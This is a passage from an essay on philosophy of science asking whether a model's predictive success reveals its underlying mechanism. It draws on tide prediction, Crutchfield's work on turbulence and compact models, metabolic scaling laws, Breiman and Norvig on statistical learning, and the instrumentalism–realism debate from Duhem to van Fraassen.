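# Whether a model that works in practice reveals its underlying mechanism: the engineering and scientific views of representation

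## What it means for a model to work and to show a mechanism

A scientific model represents some part of the world, and people use it to forecast, control or understand that part. They can forecast and control it very well even when nothing in the model resembles whatever produces the behaviour. For example, people can predict tides with either of two very different kinds of model.

Suppose that a harbour master wants the times and heights of high water for next year. One method needs little more than a record of past tides. George Darwin set out the recipe in the 1880s, and Cartwright (1977), in *Oceanic Tides*, describes how it works. Someone records the water level at the harbour, typically for a year, and extracts from the record the size and timing of a set of regular oscillations, whose frequencies astronomers already know from the motions of the Moon and Sun. Their sum, run forward,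 gives the tide table:

h(t) = h₀ + A₁ cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂ cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

Here h is the height of the water and h₀ its average. Each frequency ω comes from astronomy, and each size A and phase φ comes from the harbour's own record. The main lunar term, M2, repeats every 12.42 hours. With minor adjustments the sum stays accurate for many decades, and no step in the method uses a law of how water moves.

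The other method begins with gravity. In the 1770s Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out equations for how an ocean on a rotating Earth responds to the pull of the Moon and Sun. A computer model in this tradition uses that pull, the depth of the sea and the line of the coast to calculate the resulting waves. Unlike the table, such a model can explain why the water in the harbour rises when it does. When Cartwright wrote, ports had had satisfactory tables for over fifty years, but oceanographers still had no satisfactory map of the tides across the open ocean.

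The two methods are close in accuracy, though the table is usually more accurate at the quayside. *Accuracy assessment of global barotropic ocean tide models* (Stammer, Ray and colleagues, 2014) found that the best global models missed observations by about 0.9 cm in the deep ocean, 5.0 cm on the continental shelf and 6.5 cm at the coast, for eight major tidal terms combined. Those models also use satellite measurements of the sea surface. Models that ran on physics alone did worse, and their errors for M2 had only just come near those of a data-based solution from around 1980. A more recent physical model of the western North Atlantic, described in *A validated coupled three-dimensional hydrodynamic and spectral wind-wave model* (2025), has an average error across stations of 7.4 cm for M2. According to the LibreTexts chapter *Tide Prediction*, such results closely approximate real tides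 but fall short of what mariners need, particularly in complex estuaries and bays. British flood forecasters accordingly take the tide from gauge records and use a physical model only for the surge that the weather adds, as described in *A reassessment of the UK operational surge forecasting procedure* (Williams, Saulter and colleagues, 2018). The more accurate method is therefore often the one with no account of how the sea responds, so a good forecast does not by itself show that the model behind it has the mechanism right.

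The tide table relies partly on theory, because its makers had to know which frequencies to look for, and those frequencies come from the motions of the Moon and Sun. Its success is therefore decent evidence that those two bodies drive the tide, but it is no evidence of how the water responds to them. That response matters because so much depends on local factors, some of them unknown, that NOAA, the US ocean agency, considers it unfeasible to predict tides from the positions of the Moon and Sun alone.

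### The basic terms

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* defines a model as a representation of an object, behaviour or system that one wants to understand. The target system is the part of the world the model is about, in this case the water in the harbour. Representation is the relation between the model and its target. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, describe it as the step from a physical thing to an abstract description of it, and stress that one thing has many possible descriptions. Physicists represent an electron as a wavefunction in quantum mechanics and as a point mass in classical mechanics. An oceanographer can represent a harbour as a short list of amplitudes and phases, or as a grid of depths and flows.

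A model can represent its target badly and still represent it. Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation*, imagine a shipbuilder who has no plans of an ocean liner and uses an empty barrel as a model of it. The barrel has the wrong shape, and conclusions drawn from it will be poor, but they will still be about the liner.

Predictive success means agreement between a model's outputs and observations that nobody used in building it. Horsman and colleagues give the comparison a precise form. Take a physical system **p** and its abstract description m_p. The theory turns m_p into a predicted description, m′_p. Meanwhile the real system changes into **p′**, and the observer describes that outcome in the same terms, as m_p′. The prediction succeeds if

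|m′_p − m_p′| < ε

where ε is the tolerance. A student with a laboratory assignment will accept a larger ε than a team looking for the Higgs boson. No general rule fixes it, and Kendon (2020), in *How to Compute Using Quantum Walks*, calls the matter of when a theory is good enough a major unsolved problem in the philosophy of science. The formula compares two descriptions of the end state. The theory and the world may have taken quite different routes there, and the test will not detect it.

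A mechanism is the set of parts, activities and organisation that produce a system's behaviour, so that changing them changes the behaviour. The last condition excludes things that only indicate the behaviour. For example, a falling barometer needle predicts rain well, but pushing the needle down does not cause rain.

### Four things a model may do

People who call a model successful may mean that it fits past data, predicts new data, predicts the effect of an intervention, or describes the parts that produce the behaviour. We need to separate these four achievements to judge whether a model shows a mechanism. Craver (2014), a philosopher of neuroscience, requires any theory of explanation to distinguish explanation from prediction, control, description and measurement.

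Fitting past data is the easiest way for a model to work. If a harbour master chooses the constants in a tide table to match last year's record, it is no surprise that the table fits that year.

Predicting new data is harder, and it is usually what people mean when they say that a model works. It still requires no mechanism. In Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* the examples include Ptolemy's epicycles, which give the positions of the planets in the night sky, and Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen emits:

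λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

For n = 3, Balmer's formula gives a wavelength of 6,562 ångströms, the red line of hydrogen. Higher values of n give the other lines in the series. The formula doesn't explain why hydrogen emits light at these particular wavelengths.

An intervention is a change made to one part of a system from outside to see what else changes. Williams and colleagues list harbour works and dredging among the ways a gauge record can go out of date. After dredging, the old table keeps giving the tides of the old harbour until a gauge has recorded the new one for long enough. Someone with a physical model can enter the new depths and run it again the same afternoon. The result may be off by several centimetres, but it describes the new harbour. Craver, following the philosopher James Woodward, sees this as the practical advantage of explanations, which answer more questions about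 what would happen if things were different.

Craver cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments with chimpanzees, which could push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. Povinelli put a small trap in the floor of the tube that would catch the peanut if it came from the wrong side, and three of seven chimpanzees learned to avoid it. When he turned the tube over, so that the trap sat harmlessly on top, they still inserted the stick at the end furthest from the peanut. Apparently they had learned a rule about distance that had given the right answer in every earlier trial. This one test can't support Povinelli's broader claim about what chimpanzees lack, but it illustrates Craver's point well, because only changing the tube could expose the rule.

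Describing a mechanism's parts takes more than predicting the effects of interventions. Someone with tide records from before and after fifty dredgings could probably forecast the effect of the fifty-first without knowing any hydrodynamics. Still, success with interventions is much closer to knowing the parts than success with undisturbed data. The British forecasts show how treating a fitted term as a part of the mechanism can lead to error. The tidal term S2, with a period of exactly twelve hours, reflects both the Sun's gravity and a regular twice-daily swing in air pressure, which a gauge records together. The forecasters add a weather model to the gauge-based tide, so they count some of the weather twice, as Williams and colleagues point out. The mixture does no harm in the tide table alone, but it leads to an error when someone assumes that the term stands for one cause.

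### How-possibly and how-actually mechanisms

Many models describe parts as well as inputs and outputs, but the target may not have those parts. Craver supplied the standard terms for distinguishing these cases. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that could produce the behaviour if they existed and were organised that way. A how-actually model describes the real components, activities and organisation that produce it. How-plausibly models fall between the two and are more or less consistent with what people already know about the components.

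A slide rule multiplies numbers using two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. Sliding one along the other adds their lengths, and because log a + log b = log ab, the scale shows the product. Most people don't multiply this way, so a slide rule that matched a schoolchild's every answer would still be only a how-possibly model of the child, showing one way the child could multiply. Hodgkin and Huxley were similarly strict about their own work. Their 1952 equations for the nerve impulse can be used to derive many electrical features of neurons in many species, but Craver recounts that the two insisted the equations did not explain the impulse. Other researchers worked out the mechanism later.

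Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned the distinction into a requirement. They argue that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its elements map plausibly onto elements of the mechanism and the dependencies between its variables correspond to causal relations between the parts. Ross (2014) disputes this in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, using a mathematical model that neuroscientists use to explain and that, on Ross's account, the requirement cannot accommodate. This dispute is about which models count as explanations. Even if Ross is right, whether a model that describes a mechanism describes the real one is a separate question.

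The amount of detail in a model also doesn't settle whether it shows the mechanism. *Plausibility versus richness in mechanistic models* (Gervais and Weber, 2013) distinguishes a model's richness, the amount of detail it gives about the mechanism, from its plausibility, the probability that its claims about the parts and operations are correct. A model can be highly plausible with little detail or wrong despite a lot of it, because each added detail is another claim that could be false. Of the two, plausibility is the one that practical success might raise.

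### Two contrasts between engineering and science

Writers who set engineering against science may mean either of two things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

On the engineering view, a representation is good if it does its job, such as forecasting or control, whereas on the scientific view it is good only if it captures the structure that produces the behaviour. The physicist James Crutchfield distinguishes forecasting from finding structure. In a related philosophical debate, instrumentalists treat theories as tools, while scientific realists take successful ones to be approximately true. Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, recounts Leo Breiman's division of statistics into a large camp that tries to write down a simple model of how nature produced the data, and a small one that accepts any function, however complicated, that predicts new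 data well. Few working scientists or engineers belong wholly to one side, and Poznic (2017), in *Models in Science and Engineering*, doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between wanting to understand the world and wanting to change it.

The other contrast is direction of fit, meaning whether the model or the object should change when the two disagree. Horsman, Kendon and Stepney (2018), in *Abstraction/Representation Theory and the Natural Science of Computation*, describe it using the same gap ε. If the gap is too large, a scientist, who starts from a physical system, changes the model, while an engineer, who starts from a specification, changes the object. For example, a planet that strays from its predicted path is a problem for the theory, but if a new bridge sags below the line on the drawing, the builders fix the bridge.

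A model can be science by one contrast and engineering by the other. The tide table is engineering in its aim but science in its direction of fit, because when it disagrees with the sea, someone recalculates its constants. A clockmaker's drawing is the reverse. It is science in its aim, because it shows which wheel turns which, but engineering in its direction of fit, because when the clock runs slow the clockmaker adjusts the clock. Whether success reveals mechanism is a question about the first contrast, aim. It is hardest to answer for models like the tide table, which people fit to a world they did not build and then judge by results.

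### The question in exact form

Norvig, defending statistical models of language against Noam Chomsky, writes that engineering success "is evidence (but not proof)" of a scientifically successful model. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the evidence is weak or overwhelming. The question is how much more probable a model's success makes its account of the mechanism, and under what conditions.

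Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, shows what the answer depends on:

odds that the account is right, after the success = odds before × P(success if the account is right) / P(success if the account is wrong)

Suppose an account of a mechanism has a 50% chance of being correct before a test, and that a correct account would pass 95 times in 100. If wrong accounts would pass 80 times in 100, success raises the probability that the account is correct to about 54%. If they would pass only 5 times in 100, success raises it to 95%. These figures are invented, and in real cases people seldom know them, but they show that the value of a success as evidence depends largely on how easily a wrong account could have passed. The calculation barely applies to a bare tide table because, apart from the role of the Moon and Sun, the table contains no account to be right or wrong.

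The kind of success a model has matters for the same reason. Nearly any wrong model with enough adjustable constants will fit data its maker has already seen, but far fewer would correctly predict the height of the tide after someone has deepened the channel.

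## Crutchfield's contrast between forecasting and finding structure

James Crutchfield, who has studied chaos since the late 1970s, has long argued that forecasting a system is different from finding its structure. For example, a look-up table that lists past sequences of measurements with the value that followed each one can forecast a system without revealing its structure.

Suppose an instrument produces a signal that alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A table that predicts the next reading from the last ten has a row for each of 1,024 possible sequences, but only two of them ever occur. With those two rows filled in, the table forecasts perfectly. The rule that the signal flips at every step forecasts just as well, and it also describes how the signal is organised. The table holds only two separate facts, and a table for a more complicated signal might hold millions.

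Crutchfield's *The Calculi of Emergence* (1994) sets out a way of building models from measurements. He mentions uses in time-series analysis but writes that "the main goal is not engineering but scientific": to understand how anyone detects, measures and discovers structure in nature. In *Observing Complexity and The Complexity of Observation* (1994), he warns that measurement can badly distort what an observer can infer about structure. In an earlier essay, *Knowledge and Meaning ... Chaos and Complexity* (1992), he asks what models are good for and defines the meaning of a single measurement by the structure of the observer's model. He later cited another 1992 essay, *Semantics and Thermodynamics*, for the conclusion that theory is more than data compression.

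*The dreams of theory* (2014), Crutchfield's bluntest text on the subject, is an opinion piece against two attitudes. The first, which he calls Data Literalism, is the belief that science needs only data. The second, Computationalism, is the belief that a computer program is a theory of whatever it simulates, and that a believable simulation must include every component. Crutchfield replies that hundreds of components and parameters can hide the essential mechanisms and leave the scientist with a simulation as hard to analyse as the experiment. He denies that 30,000 lines of code that make analogies would amount to a theory of how the mind makes them. In his version of the scientific view, realistic parts are therefore not enough, and someone has to be able to see which parts matter and how they interact.

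These texts contain three claims, which need different evidence:

- Predictive success is not enough to show that anyone understands a system.
- Compact models reveal the mechanisms that produce a system's behaviour.
- Trained neural networks classify data well but "do not elucidate mechanisms".

The look-up table settles the claim about predictive success in principle. Crutchfield could draw on his own early work to address whether the problem arises in real research.

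### Turbulence

That work concerned turbulence, the irregular motion of a fast-flowing fluid. Physicists had known the equations of fluid motion for over a century, but the change from smooth to turbulent flow remained an enigma because the nonlinear equations were so hard to solve, as Swinney and Gollub wrote in *The transition to turbulence* (1978). Crutchfield adds in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) that the equations give the balance of forces at each point and instant but do not directly describe vortices or any other large structure in the flow.

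The standard account of turbulence came from the Soviet physicists Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz. They held that as a fluid flows faster, it begins to oscillate at one frequency, then also at a second, unrelated frequency, then at a third, until so many oscillations overlap that the motion looks random. The tide table is also a sum of oscillations, but astronomy supplies its frequencies in advance. Nothing supplied the frequencies for turbulence, and a sum of enough oscillations can match any finite record, so a close match would have been very weak evidence for their account.

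In 1971 David Ruelle and Floris Takens proposed a different explanation, that a few interacting variables could produce the irregularity by themselves. The system would settle onto a strange attractor, a set of states on which paths that start close together separate rapidly. If d₀ is the small initial distance between two such paths, then for a while the distance grows as

d(t) ≈ d₀ e^(λt)

Here λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. For a sum of steady oscillations, λ = 0 because two nearby paths stay about the same distance apart, while for chaos λ > 0. The two accounts therefore implied different values of λ, which experimenters could estimate if they could follow the state of the fluid.

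Experimenters usually had only the velocity at one point. Crutchfield, Norman Packard and two colleagues suggested a way around this in *Geometry from a Time Series* (1980). One version of the method uses the velocity now, a moment ago and a moment before that as three coordinates. Each instant becomes a point in an artificial space, and successive points trace a path whose shape and stability the experimenter can measure.

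Three years later, *Low-dimensional chaos in a hydrodynamic system* (Brandstater, Swift and colleagues, including Crutchfield, 1983) applied such methods to a fluid between two cylinders. The flow depended sensitively on its starting state. Although the fluid could in principle move in a vast number of ways, its motion stayed on an attractor of dimension less than 5. Crutchfield describes this as the overthrow of the Landau-Lifshitz view. His account comes from a rebuttal to a critic, but the published measurements support its central point, since steady oscillations alone cannot produce that sensitivity.

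However, the result covers a narrow range, because the measurements reached a Reynolds number only 30% above the onset of chaos. The Reynolds number rises with the speed of the flow. In 1988 Crutchfield and Kunihiko Kaneko published a paper titled *Are Attractors Relevant to Turbulence?*, and in 2014 Crutchfield still described understanding the structures in turbulent flow as only "tantalizingly within reach".

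It is also debatable whether the experiment found a mechanism. Crutchfield calls strange attractors the mechanism driving weak turbulence, but an attractor is a shape in a space of possible states, so nobody can find it in the fluid or change it separately. The experiment did provide knowledge about structure by identifying the kind of dynamics at work, but it did not identify the parts and activities responsible. In *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems* (2014), Crutchfield, Ryan James and colleagues concede much the same point when they write that the reconstruction method ignored "the dynamical mechanism that generated the turbulent motion".

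A look-up table can forecast well without capturing the mechanism, but in a chaotic system even someone with exactly the right equations will forecast badly over long periods. Suppose that errors double every second. An initial error of one part in a million becomes as large as the signal after about 20 seconds, and an instrument a thousand times more precise delays this by only ten seconds. A poor long-range forecast therefore doesn't prove that the proposed mechanism is wrong.

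### Recovering equations from data

Crutchfield and Bruce McNamara next tried to recover the equations themselves in *Equations of Motion from a Data Series* (1987). Their method first reconstructs the states of a system from a record of measurements. The user then chooses a basis, a family of simple functions such as powers of the measured quantities, and the computer looks for the combination that best predicts each state from the one before. A measure from information theory guides the choice among candidate equations, favoring extra terms only when they improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity.

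In one test, Crutchfield and McNamara applied the method to the van der Pol circuit, a standard electrical oscillator. From 2,000 data points, the method produced a seventh-order equation with 20 significant parameters. When run forward, the equation reproduced the circuit's attractor, but it was not invertible, so different states could lead to the same next state. This can't happen in the real circuit, because it obeys differential equations in which each state has exactly one past and one future.

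The circuit example is better evidence than the look-up table that a model can succeed without revealing the mechanism. The equation was explicit, and it came from a method designed to find the dynamics rather than just to forecast. It passed the obvious test, because its long-run behaviour matched the circuit's, but it was still wrong about the structure. Crutchfield and McNamara could see the error only because they knew a general property of the true dynamics. With an unfamiliar system, they might well have accepted the equation.

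The other test used a dripping tap, whose drops can fall at regular or irregular intervals depending on the flow. Crutchfield and McNamara got good equations from five of their nine data sets. In one case the plotted data looked like a chaotic band, but the method found a cycle of four repeating values blurred by noise. If that is correct, anyone looking at the plot could have mistaken the cycle for chaos. But nobody had the tap's true equation for comparison. A stronger test would be to shield the tap from vibration and air currents and see whether the band shrinks to four sharp values.

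Crutchfield later judged that the method worked quite well when the user happened to choose a basis that matched the system. With the wrong basis it "failed miserably", and it also gave no hint of where to look for a better one. The logistic map, a simple rule that can produce chaos, shows how this happens:

x_next = r x(1 − x)

Here x lies between 0 and 1, and r is a constant. In powers of x the rule has just two terms, rx and −rx². But suppose that the user has chosen sine waves as the basis. The same curve then becomes

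x(1 − x) = (8/π³) [sin(πx) + sin(3πx)/27 + sin(5πx)/125 + …]

and the series never ends. With more data the computer will keep finding more terms, and none of them will suggest trying powers of x instead. If the user stops early, each step carries a small error, which chaos then magnifies.

### Whether compact models reveal mechanisms

Crutchfield's claim about compact models begins from Occam's razor, the rule of picking the smallest model consistent with the observations. *The Calculi of Emergence* gives a more exact version, in which the best model minimises the sum of its size and its error. Both terms are needed because the smallest possible model is empty and predicts nothing, while a model with no error may just be a copy of the data. In 2014, Crutchfield adds the much stronger claim that compact models also "reveal the mechanisms that produce a system's behavior".

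Judging simplicity by a model's size can favour the wrong rule. The first sine term alone stays within 0.011 of the true curve, which has a peak of 0.25, so for someone who counts terms and can tolerate that error, the sine rule is simpler than the correct one. Crutchfield recognised in 1994 that a model's size depends on the language used to write it, and that nobody knows nature's own language beforehand. The language also affects what people notice. He gives the example of the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture that forms moving patterns. Scientists at first denied that the patterns existed, although the mixture behaved the same way before and after they accepted them.

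Crutchfield's remedy was the ε-machine, which Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in *Computational Mechanics* to be the smallest model consistent with accurate prediction. On a notebook page also called *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi makes the more modest claim that a compact description constrains theories of the causal mechanisms at work. That seems about right, because a mechanism that could not produce the regularities in the compact model must be wrong, but several mechanisms might produce them.

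### The example of metabolic scaling

Crutchfield offers a biological case in support of the stronger claim. Large animals use more energy than small ones, but less than in proportion to their mass. The Swiss biologist Max Kleiber proposed in the 1930s that an animal's resting metabolic rate B rises as the three-quarter power of its mass M:

B ∝ M^(3/4)

An older explanation predicts an exponent of two-thirds instead of three-quarters. If animals lose heat through their skin, their energy use should be proportional to their surface area, which rises as the two-thirds power of volume. Crutchfield credits this explanation to Francis Galton, though physiologists more often credit Max Rubner, who measured the metabolism of dogs in the 1880s. For an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another, the three-quarter law predicts 1,000 times the energy use, and the two-thirds law predicts about 460 times.

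Crutchfield writes that theorists found the true mechanism in the branching networks that carry nutrients around the body. He refers to *A general model for the origin of allometric scaling laws in biology*, which Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist published in 1997. They assumed that blood vessels branch until they reach every part of the body, that capillaries are the same size in all the animals compared, and that evolution has minimised the energy needed to pump blood.

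In simplified form, the argument runs as follows. Where one vessel splits into n branches, the branches together have the same cross-section as the parent, and each is shorter by a factor of n^(1/3). After k rounds of splitting there are N = n^k capillaries. The largest vessel then has N times the cross-section of a capillary and N^(1/3) times its length, so it holds N^(4/3) times as much blood. In a large network, the total volume of blood grows in the same proportion. If blood volume is proportional to body mass, then

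M ∝ N^(4/3), and so N ∝ M^(3/4)

Each capillary delivers energy at the same rate, so B is proportional to N and rises as M^(3/4).

This theory is impressive because it derives the exponent from testable claims about blood vessels and predicts what would change if vessels branched differently. It would be a good example of a compact model revealing a mechanism if it were correct, but biologists dispute both the law and the explanation.

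The three-quarters exponent may be wrong. Peter Dodds, Daniel Rothman and Joshua Weitz re-examined the data in 2001 and found little reason to prefer three-quarters to two-thirds for birds and for mammals below about 10 kg. In 2003 Craig White and Roger Seymour analysed more than 600 mammal species, correcting for body temperature and excluding animals that were probably not in a true resting state, and got two-thirds. In 2010 Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues found that no single power fits mammals well, because the relationship is curved even on a logarithmic plot.

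There is also a problem with the derivation. Van Savage, Eric Deeds and Walter Fontana showed in *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory* (2008) that the model gives an exponent of exactly three-quarters only for an infinitely large network. Over the real range of mammal sizes it predicts about 0.81, which fits the data worse. Crutchfield cites this paper as part of a healthy dialogue between theory and experiment, but it weakens the case for the mechanism more than that phrase suggests, because the agreement with three-quarters was the main evidence.

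Other mechanisms can produce the same three-quarter exponent. Jayanth Banavar, Amos Maritan and Andrea Rinaldo (1999) derived it from general limits on efficient transport, without assuming that the network repeats its shape at every scale. Crutchfield names that self-similarity as the underlying mechanism, so even a perfect three-quarter law would not show which account is right.

So Crutchfield's example doesn't support his claim. The surface-area explanation is more compact than the network model, yet he regards it as wrong. The network model's advantage is that it makes separate claims about vessels, which anatomists can test without measuring metabolism. Crutchfield also gives theory more credit than the history supports when he writes that a century of data-gathering did not lead to the new scaling laws. Kleiber found the three-quarter power by fitting measurements, more than sixty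 years before West and colleagues explained it.

### The case for putting prediction first

Leo Breiman, the statistician whose two camps Norvig describes, would have objected to Crutchfield's preference for small models. His paper *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) argues that simple models are often poor guides to nature because they predict badly, and that people still draw false conclusions from them.

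Part of his argument concerns how many simple models there are. Suppose a researcher has 30 variables and wants an equation that uses the best five. There are about 140,000 ways to choose them. Usually many of these equations fit within 1% of the best, but each gives a different account of which variables matter. The researcher who publishes the best-fitting equation has a compact model and a clear explanation, but a slightly different sample might have led to a different equation. This is underdetermination in everyday statistical practice, and choosing a compact model does not remove it.

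Breiman also used 19 measurements per patient to predict which of 155 hepatitis patients would survive. Logistic regression, a standard method that produces a short equation, was wrong in 17.4% of cases. His random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was wrong in 12.3%. He then scrambled the values of one variable at a time to see how much the forest's accuracy fell. The variables that mattered most to the forest were different from those that stood out in the regression. He concluded that a more accurate model gives more reliable information about the process behind the data, even if nobody can read the model directly.

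Breiman's argument is the best reply to Crutchfield because it accepts the scientific aim. Breiman wants to learn about nature, and he thinks accuracy is the way to do it. His evidence is fairly thin, since the gap between the two methods is about eight patients. His scrambling method can show which variables a good predictor relies on, but those variables may not be causes. Scrambling barometer readings would ruin a rain forecast, although the barometer doesn't cause the rain. Learning what would happen if a doctor changed one of the variables requires an intervention on patients.

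Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, all then at Google, went further in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They argued that in language, simple models with huge amounts of data beat elaborate models with less. Speech recognition and machine translation had advanced because people already produce enormous quantities of transcripts and translations that a computer can learn from. Translation systems at the time consisted largely of memorised tables of phrases. Halevy and colleagues also doubted that there is a compact theory of language. They pointed out that physics has short equations, whereas an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. If the grammar is long because English is complex, and not because linguists have failed to find a shorter description, a preference for small models will lead people to wrong ones.

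Crutchfield cites this paper as an example of the claim that theory is obsolete. He calls the performance of translation programs "a stunning feat" and concedes that records of real usage seem more relevant to how people communicate than any existing linguistic theory. But he compares the programs to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about someone who follows instructions to handle Chinese text without understanding it. He says a translation program looks in a table for the closest match to a sentence, so neither the program nor its builder understands the language.

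His description was too simple even then. Programs of that kind split a sentence into pieces, looked up several translations of each, and used a statistical model of the target language to choose among the combinations, so they could translate sentences that no table contained. Google began replacing this method with neural networks in 2016. The worry about scientists is still reasonable, though, because a person can own a machine that gives correct answers and be unable to explain any of them.

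Noam Chomsky has made a similar complaint. In a 2012 interview with Yarden Katz in *The Atlantic*, he imagined replacing a physics department with a computer that analyses endless videotapes of what happens outside the window. He allowed that the computer might predict the next events far better than physicists could, but said that science has never tried to achieve this. His point is that physicists make progress with experiments that remove most of the complications that a model of everything outside the window would keep.

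Norvig's reply rests partly on a sentence that Chomsky made famous in 1957, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." It is grammatical, but the same words in reverse order are not. Chomsky argued that a statistical model would rate both as equally unlikely, since neither had ever occurred in English. Norvig cites a later experiment in which Pereira trained a statistical model on newspaper text and found that it rated the grammatical version about 200,000 times more probable. The model could do this because it had inferred hidden categories of words from the text alone and used them to estimate the probability of sequences that did not appear in the text.

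Pereira's result weakens Chomsky's argument considerably. The model needed some structure to predict well in new cases, and it acquired that structure by being trained to predict. How much this reveals about mechanism depends on which system we want to explain. The hidden categories are good evidence about regularities in English but much weaker evidence about what happens in a speaker's head, because a person might produce the same regularities by other means.

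### The claim about neural networks

Pereira's model is also relevant to Crutchfield's claim that trained neural networks do not reveal mechanisms. Crutchfield makes the claim in a short passage about pattern recognition, the sorting of data into categories that people chose beforehand. His main example is an airline's telephone reservation system, which compares a caller's speech with templates that an engineer designed. It cannot discover a pattern that nobody put into it. He then describes neural networks as tools that capture correlations and classify data into given categories, and cites no experiment on what a network contains after training.

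One reading of the claim is that a trained network does not come with an explanation. This was a fair description of practice in 2014, when a scientist who trained a network to classify galaxies got labels and a long list of numbers that nobody could understand by reading them. The lack of an explanation is still a drawback of such models for someone whose goal is understanding.

The stronger reading is that nothing inside a network corresponds to the process that produced its data. Crutchfield gives no evidence for this, and it doesn't follow from the weaker reading, since people may fail to understand a model that has captured the right structure. The comparison with speech templates doesn't support it either, because networks form many of their own internal categories during training. The explainer *What is computational mechanics* recounts that researchers using Crutchfield's theory have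 since reported that some language models represent the hidden states of the process behind their training data.

Crutchfield and McNamara found the error in their equation for the van der Pol circuit by checking a property that the real dynamics had to have and that the forecasts did not test. Their example suggests that checking a network in the same way is better than trusting or distrusting networks in general, but researchers can do this only where they already know something about the true rules.

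## Philosophical arguments about success and truth

In most research, nobody can check a theory against the true rules, so its success is a large part of the evidence for it. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about how strong that evidence is. Instrumentalists say that success shows only that a theory is a good tool, while scientific realists take the success of a mature theory as good reason to believe even what it says about things nobody can see.

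### Duhem's instrumentalism

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave instrumentalism its classic statement. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he held that a physical theory's only purpose is to provide "a representation and classification of experimental laws", and that the only test of a theory is whether its consequences agree with those laws. An experimental law is a measured regularity, such as the rule for how far light bends on entering water. A theory gathers many such laws under a few principles.

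In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (first published in French in 1906), Duhem (1954) rejected the more ambitious aim of explanation. He thought that to explain something is to uncover the reality behind the appearances. Metaphysicians have never settled whether such a reality exists or what it consists of. If theories had to explain, a follower of Descartes and a follower of Newton could never agree on a theory of magnetism. Duhem therefore thought physicists should aim at something that both could check.

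Duhem's argument depends on a very demanding idea of explanation. A physiologist who shows that blocking an artery stops a muscle from working has explained something about the muscle without settling what matter ultimately is. The argument therefore doesn't rule out finding mechanisms, if "mechanisms" means parts and activities that someone can change.

Duhem also thought that theories were more than convenient tools. *Pierre Duhem's conception of natural classification* (Lugg, 1990) points out that he believed physics was converging on a natural classification, an ordering of laws that reflects a real order in nature. *Duhem* (Liston, 2017) likewise describes him as arguing against explanatory theories and for natural classifications. He thought the best sign of a natural classification was the correct prediction of a law nobody had yet observed. When a theory made such a prediction, he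 thought, physicists could not help believing in the real order, though their methods could not justify the belief. Realists later argued that the belief is justified.

### Friedman's defence of false assumptions

The economist Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that a theory should be judged only by comparing its predictions with experience, because science aims to predict what nobody has yet observed. Critics had complained that economic theory treats businessmen as if they calculated the most profitable price from complete information, which they plainly don't. Friedman replied that this does not count against the theory. An important hypothesis, he argued, explains much by little, so it must leave out nearly all the surrounding circumstances, and its assumptions will be false as descriptions. They need only be close enough for the purpose, and only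 the theory's predictions can show whether they are.

He begins with the formula s = ½gt², which gives the distance a body falls in a vacuum in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and nobody can tell from that number alone whether it is close enough to zero for the formula to work. It is close enough for a compact ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. The formula soon becomes inaccurate for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, even though the air there is thinner.

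Friedman is right that a false assumption doesn't always make a prediction wrong. But someone who knows how air resistance depends on speed and shape can work out beforehand that the formula will fail for the feather. Friedman mentions this more general theory and says only that its extra accuracy may not justify the extra effort of using it. That is often true, but the theory also lets us predict where the simple formula will fail.

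In another example, Friedman supposes that leaves grow on a tree as if each one sought the most sunlight and could move instantly to any free position. The hypothesis correctly implies that leaves are usually denser on the south side. He admits that passive growth is a more attractive explanation because it belongs to a theory that covers many other cases. Turning a potted tree around could also distinguish the two explanations. The dense side would face south again the same day if the leaves behaved as if they could move instantly, but this would take weeks or months if growth explained the pattern.

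The potted tree is a fair test by Friedman's own standard, since he wants theories to make "correct predictions about the consequences of any change in circumstances". His argument works best for someone who already knows which changes will come up. The philosopher Daniel Hausman made this point in 1992 by comparing a theory to a used car. If a road test covered every journey the buyer would ever make, the buyer would not need to look at the engine, but no road test does, so it is sensible to inspect the engine as well.

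### Putnam's no-miracles argument

The best-known argument for realism comes from Hilary Putnam, who called realism the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle. Putnam (1975) gives the example of gravity. If there is no gravitational field and no curved space-time, it is a miracle that theories about them predict what we observe. Nor can anyone explain why the laws of the older theory follow from the newer one as a limiting case. In steps, the argument is:

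1. Some theories predict with astonishing accuracy. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, gives the magnetic strength of the electron to better than one part in a billion.
2. If such a theory is approximately true, its success is what we should expect.
3. If it is not even approximately true, its success is an enormous coincidence.
4. So it is probably approximately true.

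The tide table shows that step 3 does not hold for every successful model. Its accuracy is no coincidence, because its makers took the constants from the harbour whose tides it predicts. Step 3 is more plausible when a theory predicts something that nobody used in building it, especially something different in kind from what they did use.

### Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen offers an alternative to both realism and older forms of instrumentalism. He agrees with realists that a theory about electrons makes a claim about electrons that is true or false. But he holds that science aims only for empirically adequate theories, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. Accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. *Constructive empiricism* illustrates this with the rainbow. Optical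 theory implies a coloured arc at 40 to 42 degrees, and the theory is adequate in this respect because people see one.

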